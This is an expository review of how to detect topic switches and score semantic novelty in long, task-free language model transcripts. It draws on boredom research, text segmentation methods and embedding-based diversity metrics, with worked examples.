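# Measuring topic switching and novelty in long language model transcripts without a task

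## What would boredom look like in a transcript with no task?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People nearly always give it a task, such as answering a question or fixing some code. Without a task, the model still produces text. It may stay on one subject, drift between subjects, switch abruptly, or end up repeating a single sentence until it is cut off. An unstructured transcript is a long text that a model writes without a task, whether alone, with a copy of itself or with other models.

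Some of these transcripts read as if the writer had got bored. In people, boredom mainly leads them to leave an activity once it stops yielding anything new. A boredom analogue would be a measurable pattern that plays the same role in a model. This definition describes behaviour, so meeting it would not show whether a model feels anything.

### How researchers make such transcripts

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the stretch of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Text outside it no longer affects what comes next unless other software feeds it back in. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the program draws one token at random with probabilities proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If one token scores 2 points above another, the odds of drawing it rather than the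 other are about 7 to 1 at temperature 1, about 55 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and under 3 to 1 at temperature 2.

The simplest method is to let a model continue its own text. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, did this with base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. Each run began with one sentence, such as one about a baker who counted a different number of loaves every morning. Ono Filho blocked the token that would end the document, so the model had to continue for 4,500 tokens with only that sentence and its own output as context. Without intervention, the text turned into literal loops, website footers or exam answer keys within a few hundred tokens and stayed that way.

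*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) used many short runs instead, collecting 256,000 samples of up to 4,096 tokens from sixteen models. The prompts were fragments like "Actually," or bare punctuation. The study left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks who is speaking, because with it the output was often just a question about what the user would like to discuss. Even without the template, some subjects came up more than others. Programming and mathematics made up over half of what the GPT-OSS models wrote, while Llama models leaned towards literature. A switch to mathematics in a transcript may therefore be unrelated to the previous subject.

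In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three instances of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds, speaking in random order, with no topic, goal or assigned role. Each instance received a fixed instruction, its identity, the recent dialogue and notes retrieved from earlier in the conversation.

The remaining method uses an agent, which is a model that can use tools and that a program calls repeatedly. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents a memory store and a way to message a human operator, and told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The agent's closing note from one cycle became its input for the next. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles. The software also compared the agent's reflections across cycles and sent it an advisory when they became too similar.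 This rarely happened in ten cycles, but in a longer run an agent might change the subject only because it had received an advisory.

Comparisons like that one rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The distance between two embeddings is usually measured as cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For example, the toy embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6 and a distance of 0.4, while embeddings that point in the same direction have a distance of 0. Szeider's advisory appeared when the cosine passed 0.7, and a stronger version appeared at 0.8.

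### Boredom as a signal to leave

Psychologists often define boredom as the aversive experience of "wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". This definition is hard to apply to a transcript because it describes an experience. Functional accounts are easier to apply because they describe what boredom does. *On the Function of Boredom* (Bench and Lench, 2013) argues that the emotions attached to a goal fade as a person pursues it, and that boredom then signals the person to drop the goal and find another. *A Primer on the Role of Boredom* (Wolff, Bieleke and colleagues, 2021) says that boredom tracks the diminishing returns from an ongoing activity and prompts a change.

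The boredom signal pushes people toward something different, but not toward anything in particular. Bieleke, Ripper and colleagues (2022), in *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?*, call it impartial. They cite experiments in which people who had looked at unpleasant pictures for several minutes preferred pleasant ones, while people who had looked at pleasant pictures preferred unpleasant ones.

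Boredom and curiosity both make people seek new information, so they can look identical from the outside. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to appetite, which is for something in particular. Boredom drives a person away from a source that offers little information, while curiosity draws them towards whatever would fill a specific gap in their knowledge.

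Seiler and Dan also count pure noise as a low-information environment. Noise is unpredictable, but nobody can decode anything from it, and people find it boring too. In text, a burst of random words would therefore not relieve the boredom of a stale subject, however surprising each word was.

### An experiment with two buttons

The functional view has some direct experimental support. Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, gave people two on-screen buttons. Clicking either button hid both for a second while a picture of an everyday object appeared or, in another version, a recorded German word played. Each person made 300 choices per round. Choices carried no reward or penalty, and the instructions never mentioned boredom. In the main picture condition, one button always showed the same picture, while the other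 drew from a set of 449.

The team ran this with 49 and then 53 students in the laboratory, and with 40 people online. Within a few tens of trials, people began to avoid the monotonous button, and their choices of the other one levelled off at around 80%. Part of that was a preference for one side of the screen. The researchers estimated it from rounds in which both buttons were equally monotonous or equally varied, then subtracted it. The remaining median bias against the monotonous button was 0.20 to 0.30 in the laboratory and 0.12 online, where 0 means no avoidance and 1 is the maximum.

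To find out what exactly people were avoiding, the team put another 148 people through thirteen pairings of stock sizes, 100 choices each. The ratio between the stocks turned out not to be the whole answer: the bias was larger at 8 pictures against 1 than at 64 against 8. A better predictor was the entropy of what each person had actually seen so far,

*H* = −Σ *f*ᵢ log *f*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is the relative frequency of picture *i*. A sequence of one endlessly repeated picture has an entropy of 0, and a sequence of eight pictures in equal shares has an entropy of 3 bits. When the researchers plotted choices against the difference in entropy between the buttons, conditions that had disagreed on the ratio fell on much the same curve.

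They then fitted a model to each person's choices:

*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*₀Δ*H* + *w*₁)).

Here Δ*H* is the entropy of the right-hand button minus that of the left, *w*₀ is the person's sensitivity to this difference, and *w*₁ is the side preference. The model predicted up to 77% of choices correctly when the buttons differed most, and about 60% when they were equivalent. Leaving out entropy worsened the fit far more than leaving out the side preference.

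Self-rated boredom rose from 35% of the scale before the task to 91% after it, and people described the task as unpleasant and low in arousal, which matched their descriptions of imagined boredom but not of imagined curiosity. But boredom rose whichever button people favoured. The correlation between avoiding the dull button and reporting boredom was real but modest, at 0.32 in the confirmatory sample, and most of the variation between people came from something else. Seiler and Dan later warned that information-seeking behaviour alone cannot show whether boredom or curiosity is behind it, and recommended adding questionnaires for both, which a transcript alone does not include.

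### What this predicts for text

The participants' pictures came from outside, but the only input in a closed transcript is text that the model or its conversation partners wrote earlier. Staying on the current subject is therefore the equivalent of pressing the button, and the only way to stop is to write about something else. The functional view predicts that semantic novelty, meaning how far a turn's meaning is from that of the earlier text, will fall while the subject stays the same, that the subject will then change, and that novelty will recover.

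The order alone is weak evidence, since any long enough transcript will contain it somewhere. A stronger prediction is that, if staleness drives the switching, the switching hazard (the probability that a topic ends at the next turn, given that it has lasted until now) should rise as recent novelty falls. For example, if two topics have both lasted twenty turns, the one that has stopped producing new material should be more likely to end.

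Recovery of novelty after a switch is less certain, even in people. Elpidorou (2014), in *The bright side of boredom*, argues that changing activity relieves boredom only if the person finds the new activity satisfying. Tam and Inzlicht, in *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, report from seven experiments with 1,223 people that skipping between and through videos makes viewers more bored. Boredom may not reliably lead to switching either. Drody, Ralph and colleagues (2022), in *Boredom and Media Multitasking*, found no direct evidence that inducing boredom led people to put on a video during a memory task. A transcript could therefore contain a response to staleness even if novelty stays low after a switch. Requiring recovery is still useful because it rules out cases where the model has only reworded old content.

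### Four patterns

Suppose a model is writing about lighthouse lenses. It explains how rings of glass bend light into a beam, then how keepers cleaned them. Its next three turns repeat, in slightly different words, that the rings bend light into a beam. Then it writes, "Leaving lenses aside, why does bread go stale?" and spends the following turns on starch and moisture. This is boredom-like switching because the model had stopped saying anything new about lenses, moved to a subject with no particular connection to them, and then produced new content.

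In disengagement without switching, the model's replies show less effort or content, but the subject stays the same. For example, the model writes a full paragraph on grinding glass, then "Yes, the lenses were remarkable", then "Truly remarkable." The count of topic changes would be zero, although a human reader would probably find this the most bored-sounding of all the passages.

Drift is gradual movement that comes from each turn building on the last. A text about lighthouses can move from lenses to the ships that steered by their light, then to cargoes, salt and curing ham, without ever going stale. Measurements can easily blur the difference between drift and staleness. In the two-model conversations of *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the distance from the opening topic kept growing while the wording became more repetitive, so whether the models appeared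 to be exploring or exhausted would depend on which of the two was measured.

Lock-in means settling into one narrow subject, style or loop and staying there, as in "The lamp turns and the light returns. The lamp turns and the light returns." In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), 35 of 50 opening sentences led to repetition within 25 turns, with each model reproducing the other's last output.

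Lock-in can also look like variety. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reproduces an output built on the frame "Wait, I'll check if I should mention that I can write prayer", followed by "No. Okay." The frame repeats with "prayer" replaced by faith, religion, god, soul, and eventually the parts of the human body, until the output reaches the length limit. Judged by its nouns, the text changes subject in every sentence. Kwon and Zou's test for degenerate text looks for a phrase of at least ten characters that occurs at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. It would miss a frame whose noun keeps changing.

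### Why a change of subject proves little

Drift and chance can both change the subject. At any temperature above zero, the program sometimes draws an unlikely token, and the text follows it. The cause can also be outside the model. Ono Filho's main experiments inserted a short phrase every few hundred tokens. The baker's story was still going over the loaf count after 2,000 tokens. The inserted phrase was "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,", and the model continued with an old woman and her ailing cat. The scheduled insertion caused the switch, but without the experimenter's log, a stale passage followed by an abrupt change to new, unrelated material looks like textbook boredom.

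Some topic changes look more like curiosity than boredom. One of Szeider's agents began with ant colonies. While going through the ways ant-inspired algorithms fail, it came up with the idea of a "negative pheromone" that marks bad routes, and it spent the remaining cycles on the mathematics and code for that idea. Its focus moved to a specific gap that its earlier work had revealed, and nothing suggests that it had run out of ideas about ants.

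### Two readings of lock-in

A loop has two nearly opposite possible explanations. The model may have disengaged, leaving only repetition, or nothing in the process may respond to staleness, so the loop continues. Elpidorou writes that without boredom people would stay trapped in unfulfilling situations. On that view, a looping transcript is evidence that the boredom signal is missing. Bieleke and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in people who are often bored, who may feel an urge to escape but fail to act on it, or may lack the urge.

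Repetition may also have simpler explanations. Ono Filho cites earlier work showing that a repeated token becomes more probable each time it repeats, which would reinforce a loop without anything like a mood. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent that was free to choose its own tasks sometimes set itself the same one again because it had not stored a note that the task was done. Nothing in its context showed that the task was old, so the agent could not react to the repetition.

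Animal researchers have the same problem with a caged animal that lies still. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) reasoned that a bored mink should show more interest in everything, even unpleasant things, and an apathetic one less. They presented 29 mink with ten stimuli, from a moving toothbrush to puffs of air. The 16 mink in bare cages made contact faster than the 13 in enriched ones, across all types of stimulus. On some measures, mink that spent more time lying awake and inactive also explored more, though Meagher and Mason want that result replicated.

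The equivalent test for a looping model would be to insert a new subject and see whether the text continues with it. But Ono Filho's insertions show that a base model, which works by predicting the next token, will continue almost any sentence that comes last, so uptake alone is weak evidence of interest. A fairer test would insert the same new subject during stale stretches and fresh ones and compare the uptake, much as the mink study compared animals in bare cages with animals in enriched ones.

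## How can a transcript be divided into topics and its switches counted?

Researchers need to know where each topic ends before they can test whether stale topics end sooner. They can look for points where the text stops resembling what came just before, group the turns by subject, or ask a language model to mark the boundaries. All three methods have trouble with gradual change, as in the lighthouse text that drifted from lenses to ham.

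### Dips in similarity

The classic method, TextTiling, relies on vocabulary: when the subject changes, many of the words change with it. Hearst (1997), in *TextTiling*, describes the steps, which with the default settings are roughly these:

1. Cut the text into strips of 20 words. Leave common words such as "the" out of the comparisons and reduce the others to their roots.
2. At each gap between strips, count the words in the ten strips before it and the ten after it, and take the cosine between the two lists of counts. The score is 0 if the two blocks share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.
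3. Smooth the scores by averaging each one with its neighbours.
4. Measure the depth of each dip by climbing to the nearest peak on either side and adding the two differences. A score of 0.2 between peaks of 0.5 and 0.6 has a depth of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
5. Mark a boundary wherever the depth exceeds a cutoff, keeping boundaries at least three strips apart.

TextTiling sets the cutoff at the text's average depth minus one standard deviation, or minus half of one in a stricter version. Both values are below the average, so even a text with only shallow dips gets boundaries. If a model wrote 5,000 words about lighthouse lenses, TextTiling would probably still divide them. This suits Hearst's purpose of finding subtopics within an article, but it makes the raw counts a poor way to compare a transcript that changes topic often with one that stays on a single topic. Using one fixed cutoff for all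 transcripts would help, although Hearst warns that the right number of segments depends on a text's structure and style.

A gradual change of vocabulary produces a long flat valley between two peaks, and Hearst concedes that such valleys fit the method's assumptions poorly. If the text drifts at a steady pace throughout, every pair of adjacent blocks is about equally similar, so there may be no valley, even if the opening and the ending have nothing in common.

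TextTiling also did badly on a chatty article about office politics, which consisted of anecdotes full of quotations. The best clues to a new anecdote were changes between "he" and "she", but the method discards both words because they are common. The same problem could easily occur in transcripts where a model tells stories.

The embedding version looks for dips in much the same way but replaces the word counts with embeddings, so that "ship" and "vessel" count as similar. Choi, Jeon and Kang (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cue-Grounded Topic Segmentation of Spoken Documents*, ran both versions on six collections of transcripts, mostly of meetings and videos. They counted a boundary as correct if it fell within two sentences of a real one. For every 100 real boundaries, TextTiling found 62 and added 1,362 false ones, while the embedding version found 13 and added 72. Yet both had the same average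 F1 of 0.144, which is poor. F1 combines the share of marked boundaries that are correct with the share of real boundaries found. On these figures, TextTiling would count about 17 times as many switches as the embedding version in the same text.

### Groups of turns

Clustering sorts turns by meaning, regardless of their order. Fischer and Ram (2024), in *Personality Differences Drive Conversational Dynamics*, applied it to 1,655 video calls between strangers. They computed an embedding of 768 numbers for each turn and compressed it to two numbers with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. They then fitted clusters to a sample of ten turns per conversation, used a statistical criterion to choose nine clusters, and assigned every turn to one of them. A switch is then any point where consecutive turns belong to different clusters. Unlike the dip method, clustering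 can show that a conversation has returned to an earlier subject.

But the clusters don't always match what a reader would call a topic. The most distinctive words of one cluster included "dog", "mask", "cat", "vote" and "trump", so a conversation could move from pets to an election and stay in the same cluster. Fischer and Ram describe some clusters as catch-alls.

Slow change causes the opposite error. A drifting text may stay near the border between two clusters for a while, and every small move across that border counts as a switch. The lighthouse text could alternate between "ships" and "trade" for ten turns and seem to change topic constantly. Requiring a new cluster to last at least two turns would remove most of these false switches, but it would also remove real one-turn digressions.

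### Asking a language model

Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett (2026), in *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models*, insert a number between each pair of sentences and ask a model to list the numbers where the topic changes. The model doesn't have to copy out the text, which it might alter. For long documents, they send overlapping sections so that the model has some context on both sides of every boundary they keep. Their software then merges segments shorter than 50 words and asks the model to split any longer than 500.

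In a 2023 test on Wikipedia articles without their headings, GPT-3.5 matched the original section breaks better than an embedding method did, scoring 0.25 against 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On artificial articles that joined sections from unrelated subjects, the embedding method scored higher, 0.46 to 0.29. A language model may therefore be most useful where the change is subtle. On messy documents, GPT-3.5 sometimes listed boundaries at regular intervals, such as 76, 79, 82, 85, and continued past the last sentence. When Choi and colleagues ran the GPT-3.5 method with six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, it still added 476 false boundaries for every 100 real ones.

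Length limits are a particular danger because they can create switches where the topic hasn't changed. With a maximum of 500 words per segment, a 5,000-word text about a single subject must have at least ten segments, and so at least nine switches. *CIG* (2026), which measures how much information a discussion gains, uses a prompt that asks for segments of 450 to 700 words or at most 20 turns. It runs the model five times and pools the votes, giving half a vote to neighbouring positions. Pooling makes the boundaries more stable, but the prompt still largely determines how long a topic lasts. Such limits may be fine for cutting a discussion into manageable pieces, but they would invalidate a measurement of dwell time.

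Choi and colleagues instead ask the model to quote the phrases that open new topics, and use their positions as boundaries. If it finds too few, a second prompt asks for changes in content. For every 100 real boundaries, this method found 56 and added 58 false ones, the fewest false boundaries of any method they compared. It should work well on a line like "Leaving lenses aside, why does bread go stale?" When a topic drifts slowly, there is no such line, so the method would depend entirely on the second prompt. In the tests, 80 to 93% of documents never needed that prompt, but people in meetings often announce the next item, and a model writing to itself may not.

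### How finely people divide a text

Human annotators usually supply the standard for these methods, and they disagree too. Hearst asked seven readers to mark topic changes in 12 magazine articles, without telling them how finely to divide the text. On average they marked 39.1% of the paragraph breaks. Two people marking breaks at random at that rate would agree 0.391² + 0.609² = 52.4% of the time, so Hearst used kappa, which discounts chance agreement:

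κ = (*P*(A) − *P*(E)) / (1 − *P*(E)).

Here *P*(A) is the observed agreement and *P*(E) is the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.647, which corresponds to about 83% raw agreement. These figures slightly overstate agreement because Hearst compared each reader with a group judgment that included that reader's own marks.

Clear instructions can greatly improve agreement between coders. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025), three researchers coded which utterances belonged to the same thread, discussed their disagreements and refined a shared guidebook. By the fourth transcript, they had reached a kappa of 0.89.

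Language models come fairly close to people at naming topics. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) compared a model with two human annotators on 100 prompts and seven topics. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 between model and human and 0.72 between the two humans. Finding where a topic begins and ends is harder. In *CzechTopic* (2026), a test on historical documents, the stronger models approached human performance at detecting which topics were present but did worse than people at locating the relevant words. A model may therefore be better at detecting that an earlier topic has returned than at locating where the switch happened.

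Thinking aloud is probably the closest human equivalent to model text written without a task. In *The think aloud paradigm reveals differences in the content, dynamics and conceptual scope...*, Raffaelli, Mills and colleagues (2021) asked students to sit alone in a room for ten minutes and say whatever came to mind. Three raters divided each of the 27 usable transcripts into separate thoughts and sorted the transitions into two kinds. A strong transition is abrupt and has no obvious link in content, as when one speaker moved from wanting a new job to missing a dog. An associational transition connects thoughts that share something but belong to different themes, as when another speaker moved from Japanese subtitles to their own choices about learning a language.

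On average, a student produced 28 thoughts of about 60 words each, with 20 strong transitions and 7 associational ones. That is about 17 switches per 1,000 words if only strong transitions count, and about 23 if both types do. The distinction matters because boredom, which doesn't favor any particular next topic, should mostly produce strong transitions, while drift should mostly produce associational ones. Raters agreed poorly on the number of associational transitions, so that count is the least reliable, though it is the most relevant to drift.

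Schmidt, Bergey and colleagues (2025) studied granularity on a larger scale in *Dynamics of topic exploration in conversation*. They had 1,505 people mark topic shifts in 200 video calls between strangers, with 3 to 11 annotators per call. The coarsest third of annotators marked fewer than 17 shifts each, and the most granular third marked more than 26. In a call of average length (357 turns), topics would last about 20 turns with 17 shifts and about 13 turns with 26. The full spread was wider, because these figures exclude people who made fewer than 7 marks or 40 or more.

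Schmidt and colleagues treated two marks as matching if they were within five turns of each other. The average overlap, meaning matching marks divided by all distinct marks, was 0.293. At that overlap, two annotators who each placed 20 marks would match on about nine.

Still, the marks matched measurable changes in the conversation. The similarity between the ten turns before and the ten turns after dropped sharply at annotated shifts. The drop was similar for coarse and granular annotators, so by this measure their marks were about equally valid. The drop was no longer statistically significant with windows of 15 or 20 turns, perhaps because longer windows are more likely to contain another shift.

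Schmidt and colleagues consider the objection that conversations only drift, and that annotators invent a new label once the content has changed enough. They reply that steady drift would not produce sharp drops. But drift in uneven steps could, if annotators tend to mark the biggest steps.

### Switch rate, dwell time and return rate

If two careful readers can divide the same conversation into 15 topics or 30, a switch rate has no meaning without a stated granularity. Suppose a transcript has *T* turns and *L* tokens, and a segmentation at some granularity gives *S* switches. Of these, *R* lead back to a topic that the transcript had left earlier. The basic measures are:

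- **Switch rate per turn:** *S* / (*T* − 1), because a transcript of *T* turns has *T* − 1 gaps where a switch could fall.
- **Switch rate per 1,000 tokens:** 1,000 × *S* / *L*.
- **Mean dwell time:** *T* / (*S* + 1) turns, or *L* / (*S* + 1) tokens.
- **Return rate:** *R* / *S*, which is undefined if there are no switches.

The rate per token is needed because models write different amounts per turn. A 400-token turn can cover several subjects, and a method that detects switches only between turns will miss any within it. The mean dwell time also treats the last topic as finished, although the transcript may have ended partway through it.

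Here is an invented transcript of 12 turns and 1,500 tokens, with two defensible ways of dividing it:

| Turn | Content | Coarse topic | Fine topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why honeycomb cells are hexagonal | Bees | Comb |
| 2 | How bees make wax | Bees | Comb |
| 3 | How nectar becomes honey | Bees | Honey |
| 4 | Why honey keeps for years | Bees | Honey |
| 5 | How a bee dances to show where flowers are | Bees | Dances |
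| 6 | How other bees follow the dance | Bees | Dances |
| 7 | Why glaciers flow | Glaciers | Ice flow |
| 8 | How glaciers carve valleys | Glaciers | Valleys |
| 9 | Why those valleys are U-shaped | Glaciers | Valleys |
| 10 | How bees keep warm in winter | Bees | Wintering |
| 11 | What bees eat in winter | Bees | Wintering |
| 12 | Why some colonies die before spring | Bees | Wintering |

The measures come out like this:

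| Measure | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 2 | 5 |
| Switch rate per turn | 2/11 = 0.18 | 5/11 = 0.45 |
| Switch rate per 1,000 tokens | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Mean dwell time | 4 turns (500 tokens) | 2 turns (250 tokens) |
| Return rate | 1/2 = 50% | 0/5 = 0% |

The fine segmentation gives two and a half times the switch rate for the same text. It also removes the return to bees, because wintering now counts as a new topic. A reader might conclude that the model keeps returning to a favourite subject if they saw only the coarse figures, or that it never revisits anything if they saw only the fine ones.

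Using the same software settings on every transcript does not fully solve this. Coen (2025), in *When F1 Fails*, ran one boundary detector with fixed settings on eight collections of dialogue. The detector marked 0.76 times as many boundaries as the human annotators did in a collection of casual chat, and 17.56 times as many in a collection of meetings. Some of that gap arose because the annotators had divided some collections into finer topics than others.

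A safer approach is to vary the threshold, as Coen does across 19 values, and compare transcripts at each one. If one transcript switches more than another at every threshold, the result does not depend on which threshold is chosen. If the order reverses at some thresholds, reporting a single rate would be misleading.

### Scoring a segmentation

Before relying on automatic counts, researchers can mark topic boundaries in some transcripts by hand and check how well the automatic ones match. Exact matching is too harsh, since a boundary that is one turn off counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The usual alternatives are *P*ₖ and WindowDiff, which slide a window across the text. Both are error rates, so 0 is a perfect score.

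*P*ₖ is the share of pairs of turns, *k* turns apart, for which the two segmentations differ on whether both turns belong to the same topic. The distance *k* is half the average topic length in the human reference. If the coarse division of the bee transcript is the reference, the average topic lasts 4 turns, so *k* = 2 and there are ten pairs. The fine division differs from the reference on five of them (turns 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 6, and 7 and 9), so *P*ₖ is 0.5.

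*A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation* (Pevzner and Hearst, 2002) identifies several flaws in this score. Missing a boundary typically adds *k* errors, while inserting a false one adds about half as many on average. *P*ₖ also doesn't account for how many boundaries lie between the two turns. Between turns 6 and 8, the coarse division has one boundary and the fine division has two, but *P*ₖ records no error because both divisions put those turns in different topics.

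WindowDiff, which Pevzner and Hearst proposed as a replacement, compares the number of boundaries:

WindowDiff = (1 / (*N* − *k*)) Σ [*b*ref(*i*, *i* + *k*) ≠ *b*hyp(*i*, *i* + *k*)].

Here *N* is the number of turns, and *b*ref and *b*hyp are the numbers of boundaries between the two turns in the reference and in the segmentation under test. The bracket is 1 when these two numbers differ and 0 otherwise. The pair of turns 6 and 8 now counts as an error, which raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6. WindowDiff has a smaller flaw, in that it gives too little weight to errors near the start and end of a text. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) mentions padding both ends by *k* as a correction.

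A bigger problem is that both measures can favor an algorithm that detects no switches over one that finds every switch and also divides the topics further. An algorithm that marks no boundaries in the bee transcript disagrees with the coarse reference on only four of the ten pairs, so it scores 0.4 on both measures. That is better than the fine division does, even though the fine division contains both of the reference's boundaries.

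Coen found a related problem with a version of F1 that accepts boundaries up to one turn off. Randomly placed boundaries, as many as the annotators had marked, scored 0.678 on one collection and 0.664 on another, while a trained detector with its standard threshold scored 0.584 and 0.512. Topics in those collections last a few messages, so a random boundary often falls within one turn of a real one.

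Coen therefore recommends reporting three more figures. The boundary ratio is the number of marked boundaries divided by the number in the reference. Purity is the share of turns that remain if each marked segment keeps only the turns from the reference topic it overlaps most. Coverage is the share that remain if each reference topic keeps only the turns in the marked segment it overlaps most. For the bee transcript, the fine division has a boundary ratio of 2.5, a purity of 1 and a coverage of 7/12, or 0.58. These values show that it splits the coarse topics but never mixes them. With no boundaries marked, the ratio is 0, purity falls to 0.5 and coverage is 1. Purity cannot fall when an algorithm adds boundaries, so a high purity means little without the ratio.

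All of these scores need a human reference, and Coen knew of no public collection of long, open-ended conversations between people and AI with topic boundaries marked turn by turn. Results from meetings or small talk may not carry over to a model talking to itself. Researchers counting switches in unstructured transcripts will probably have to annotate their own sample, which should include plenty of slow-moving passages, using a written rule for what counts as a new topic.

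## How are semantic novelty and self-similarity scored?

Embedding scores compare the meaning of each turn with that of other turns, so unlike switch counts, they don't depend on topic boundaries. Researchers still have to choose which other turns to compare with, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same transcript.

Suppose three transcripts of four turns each run AAAA, ABAB and ABCD, where each letter is the subject of one turn and the four subjects are unrelated. Suppose also that the cosine distance between two turns is 0 if they share a subject and 1 if they don't. In the formulas below, *e*ₜ is the unit-length embedding of turn *t*, *d*(*t*, *i*) is the cosine distance between turns *t* and *i*, and *n* is the number of turns.

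| Score | Formula | AAAA | ABAB | ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the previous turn | *d*(*t*, *t* − 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Distance to the first turn | *d*(*t*, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Distance to the nearest earlier turn | min *d*(*t*, *i*) over *i* < *t* | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Mean distance to all earlier turns | Σ *d*(*t*, *i*) / (*t* − 1) over *i* < *t* | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.67 | 1, 1, 1 |
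| Dispersion around the centroid | Σ ‖*e*ₜ − *μ*‖² / *n* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Vendi Score | exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ log *λ*ᵢ) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If a cell has three numbers, they are the values at turns 2, 3 and 4. Dispersion and the Vendi Score give one number for the whole transcript. The centroid *μ* is the average of all the embeddings, and the *λ*ᵢ are explained below.

### Comparing a turn with earlier turns

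Distance to the previous turn measures the size of the latest step. It is 1 at every step of both ABAB and ABCD, so it doesn't distinguish a model that alternates between two subjects from one that keeps finding new ones. It also stays small throughout a slow drift, however far the text ends up from where it began.

Distance to the first turn does detect drift. Kong and colleagues use it on blocks of ten rounds instead of single turns and call it within-run semantic diversity. The name is a little misleading because the score doesn't measure spread: the sequence ABBB gives 1, 1, 1, the same as ABCD. A curve that rises and then flattens could therefore come from a model that got stuck on a new topic, or from one that keeps moving to new topics equally far from its opening.

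When Kong and colleagues trained a model to produce more varied dialogue, the training raised the dialogue's distance from its first ten rounds by 0.403. When they measured distance from rounds 11 to 20 instead, the gain was only 0.094 and no longer statistically significant, so most of the apparent exploration was one early jump.

Distance to the nearest earlier turn comes closest to what semantic novelty means. It is 1 when B first appears in ABAB and 0 from then on, while every turn after the first in ABCD scores 1. Its main weakness is that later turns have more earlier turns to match, so this distance tends to fall as a transcript grows, even if the model gets no more repetitive. Comparing each turn with a fixed number of recent turns removes that trend, but then a return to a much older subject is scored as new.

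Each turn should be compared only with earlier turns. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) examine a score that adds up each item's distance to its nearest neighbour anywhere in the set. A set of eight different points that each occur twice scores 0, which is lower than the score for fifteen copies of one point plus a single outlier. A transcript that visits topics in the order ABCDABCD would also score 0. With only earlier turns counted, the first visits to B, C and D score 1 each and the second visits score 0.

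The mean distance to all earlier turns comes from research on free association, where people respond to each word with the next one that comes to mind. Gray, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Forward Flow*, average it over the whole sequence, starting at the second thought:

Forward flow = (1 / (*n* − 1)) Σₜ [Σ *d*(*t*, *i*) / (*t* − 1)].

This gives 0 for AAAA, 0.72 for ABAB and 1 for ABCD. Gray and colleagues contrast "candy, sugar, delicious, yummy, treat" with "candy, store, warehouse, forklift, safety". The second list has higher forward flow because "forklift" and "safety" are both far from "candy", even though they may be close to each other.

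Averaging makes late repetition hard to see. Suppose a model covers 20 unrelated subjects, one per turn, and then keeps repeating the last turn. The first repeat scores 19/20, or 0.95, and the twentieth still scores 19/39, or 0.49. Scoring each turn by its distance to the nearest earlier turn would give every repeat a 0.

### Counting the subjects in a set

Dispersion around the centroid is the average squared distance between each embedding and the mean embedding. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* uses it to measure how tightly each model's final turns cluster across many debates. The study first subtracts the mean embedding for each debate topic, so that what remains is mostly style and stance. This step is unsuitable for measuring topic switches because it removes the differences between topics.

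Dispersion flattens out quickly as the number of subjects grows. For *k* unrelated subjects in equal shares, it is 1 − 1/*k*, which is 0.5 for two subjects, 0.75 for four and 0.95 for twenty. Another twenty subjects would add only 0.025.

For embeddings of length 1, dispersion is the average distance between pairs of turns, multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n*. It therefore shares the known problems of average distance, such as scoring a few extremes higher than broad coverage. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 16 points in a square have an average distance of 0.91 when four are stacked in each corner, but 0.71 when they are spread evenly.

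The Vendi Score avoids the flattening. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers convert the mix of species in a population into an effective number of species. The calculation for a transcript goes like this:

1. Fill an *n* × *n* table *K* with the cosine similarity between every pair of turns.
2. Divide every entry by *n* and compute the eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ of the result. They add up to 1, and each one is roughly the share of the transcript that lies along one independent direction of meaning.
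3. Compute the entropy of those shares, −Σ *λ*ᵢ log *λ*ᵢ, and raise *e* to that power.

For AAAA, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is *e*⁰ = 1. ABAB has two eigenvalues of ½, which give an entropy of log 2 and a score of 2. ABCD has four eigenvalues of ¼ and a score of 4.

The Vendi Score doesn't depend on the order of turns. AABB and ABAB both score 2, although AABB has one switch and ABAB has three. The score also can't exceed the number of turns, *n*, so the samples being compared should have the same number of turns, or their scores should be divided by *n*, as Kong and colleagues do.

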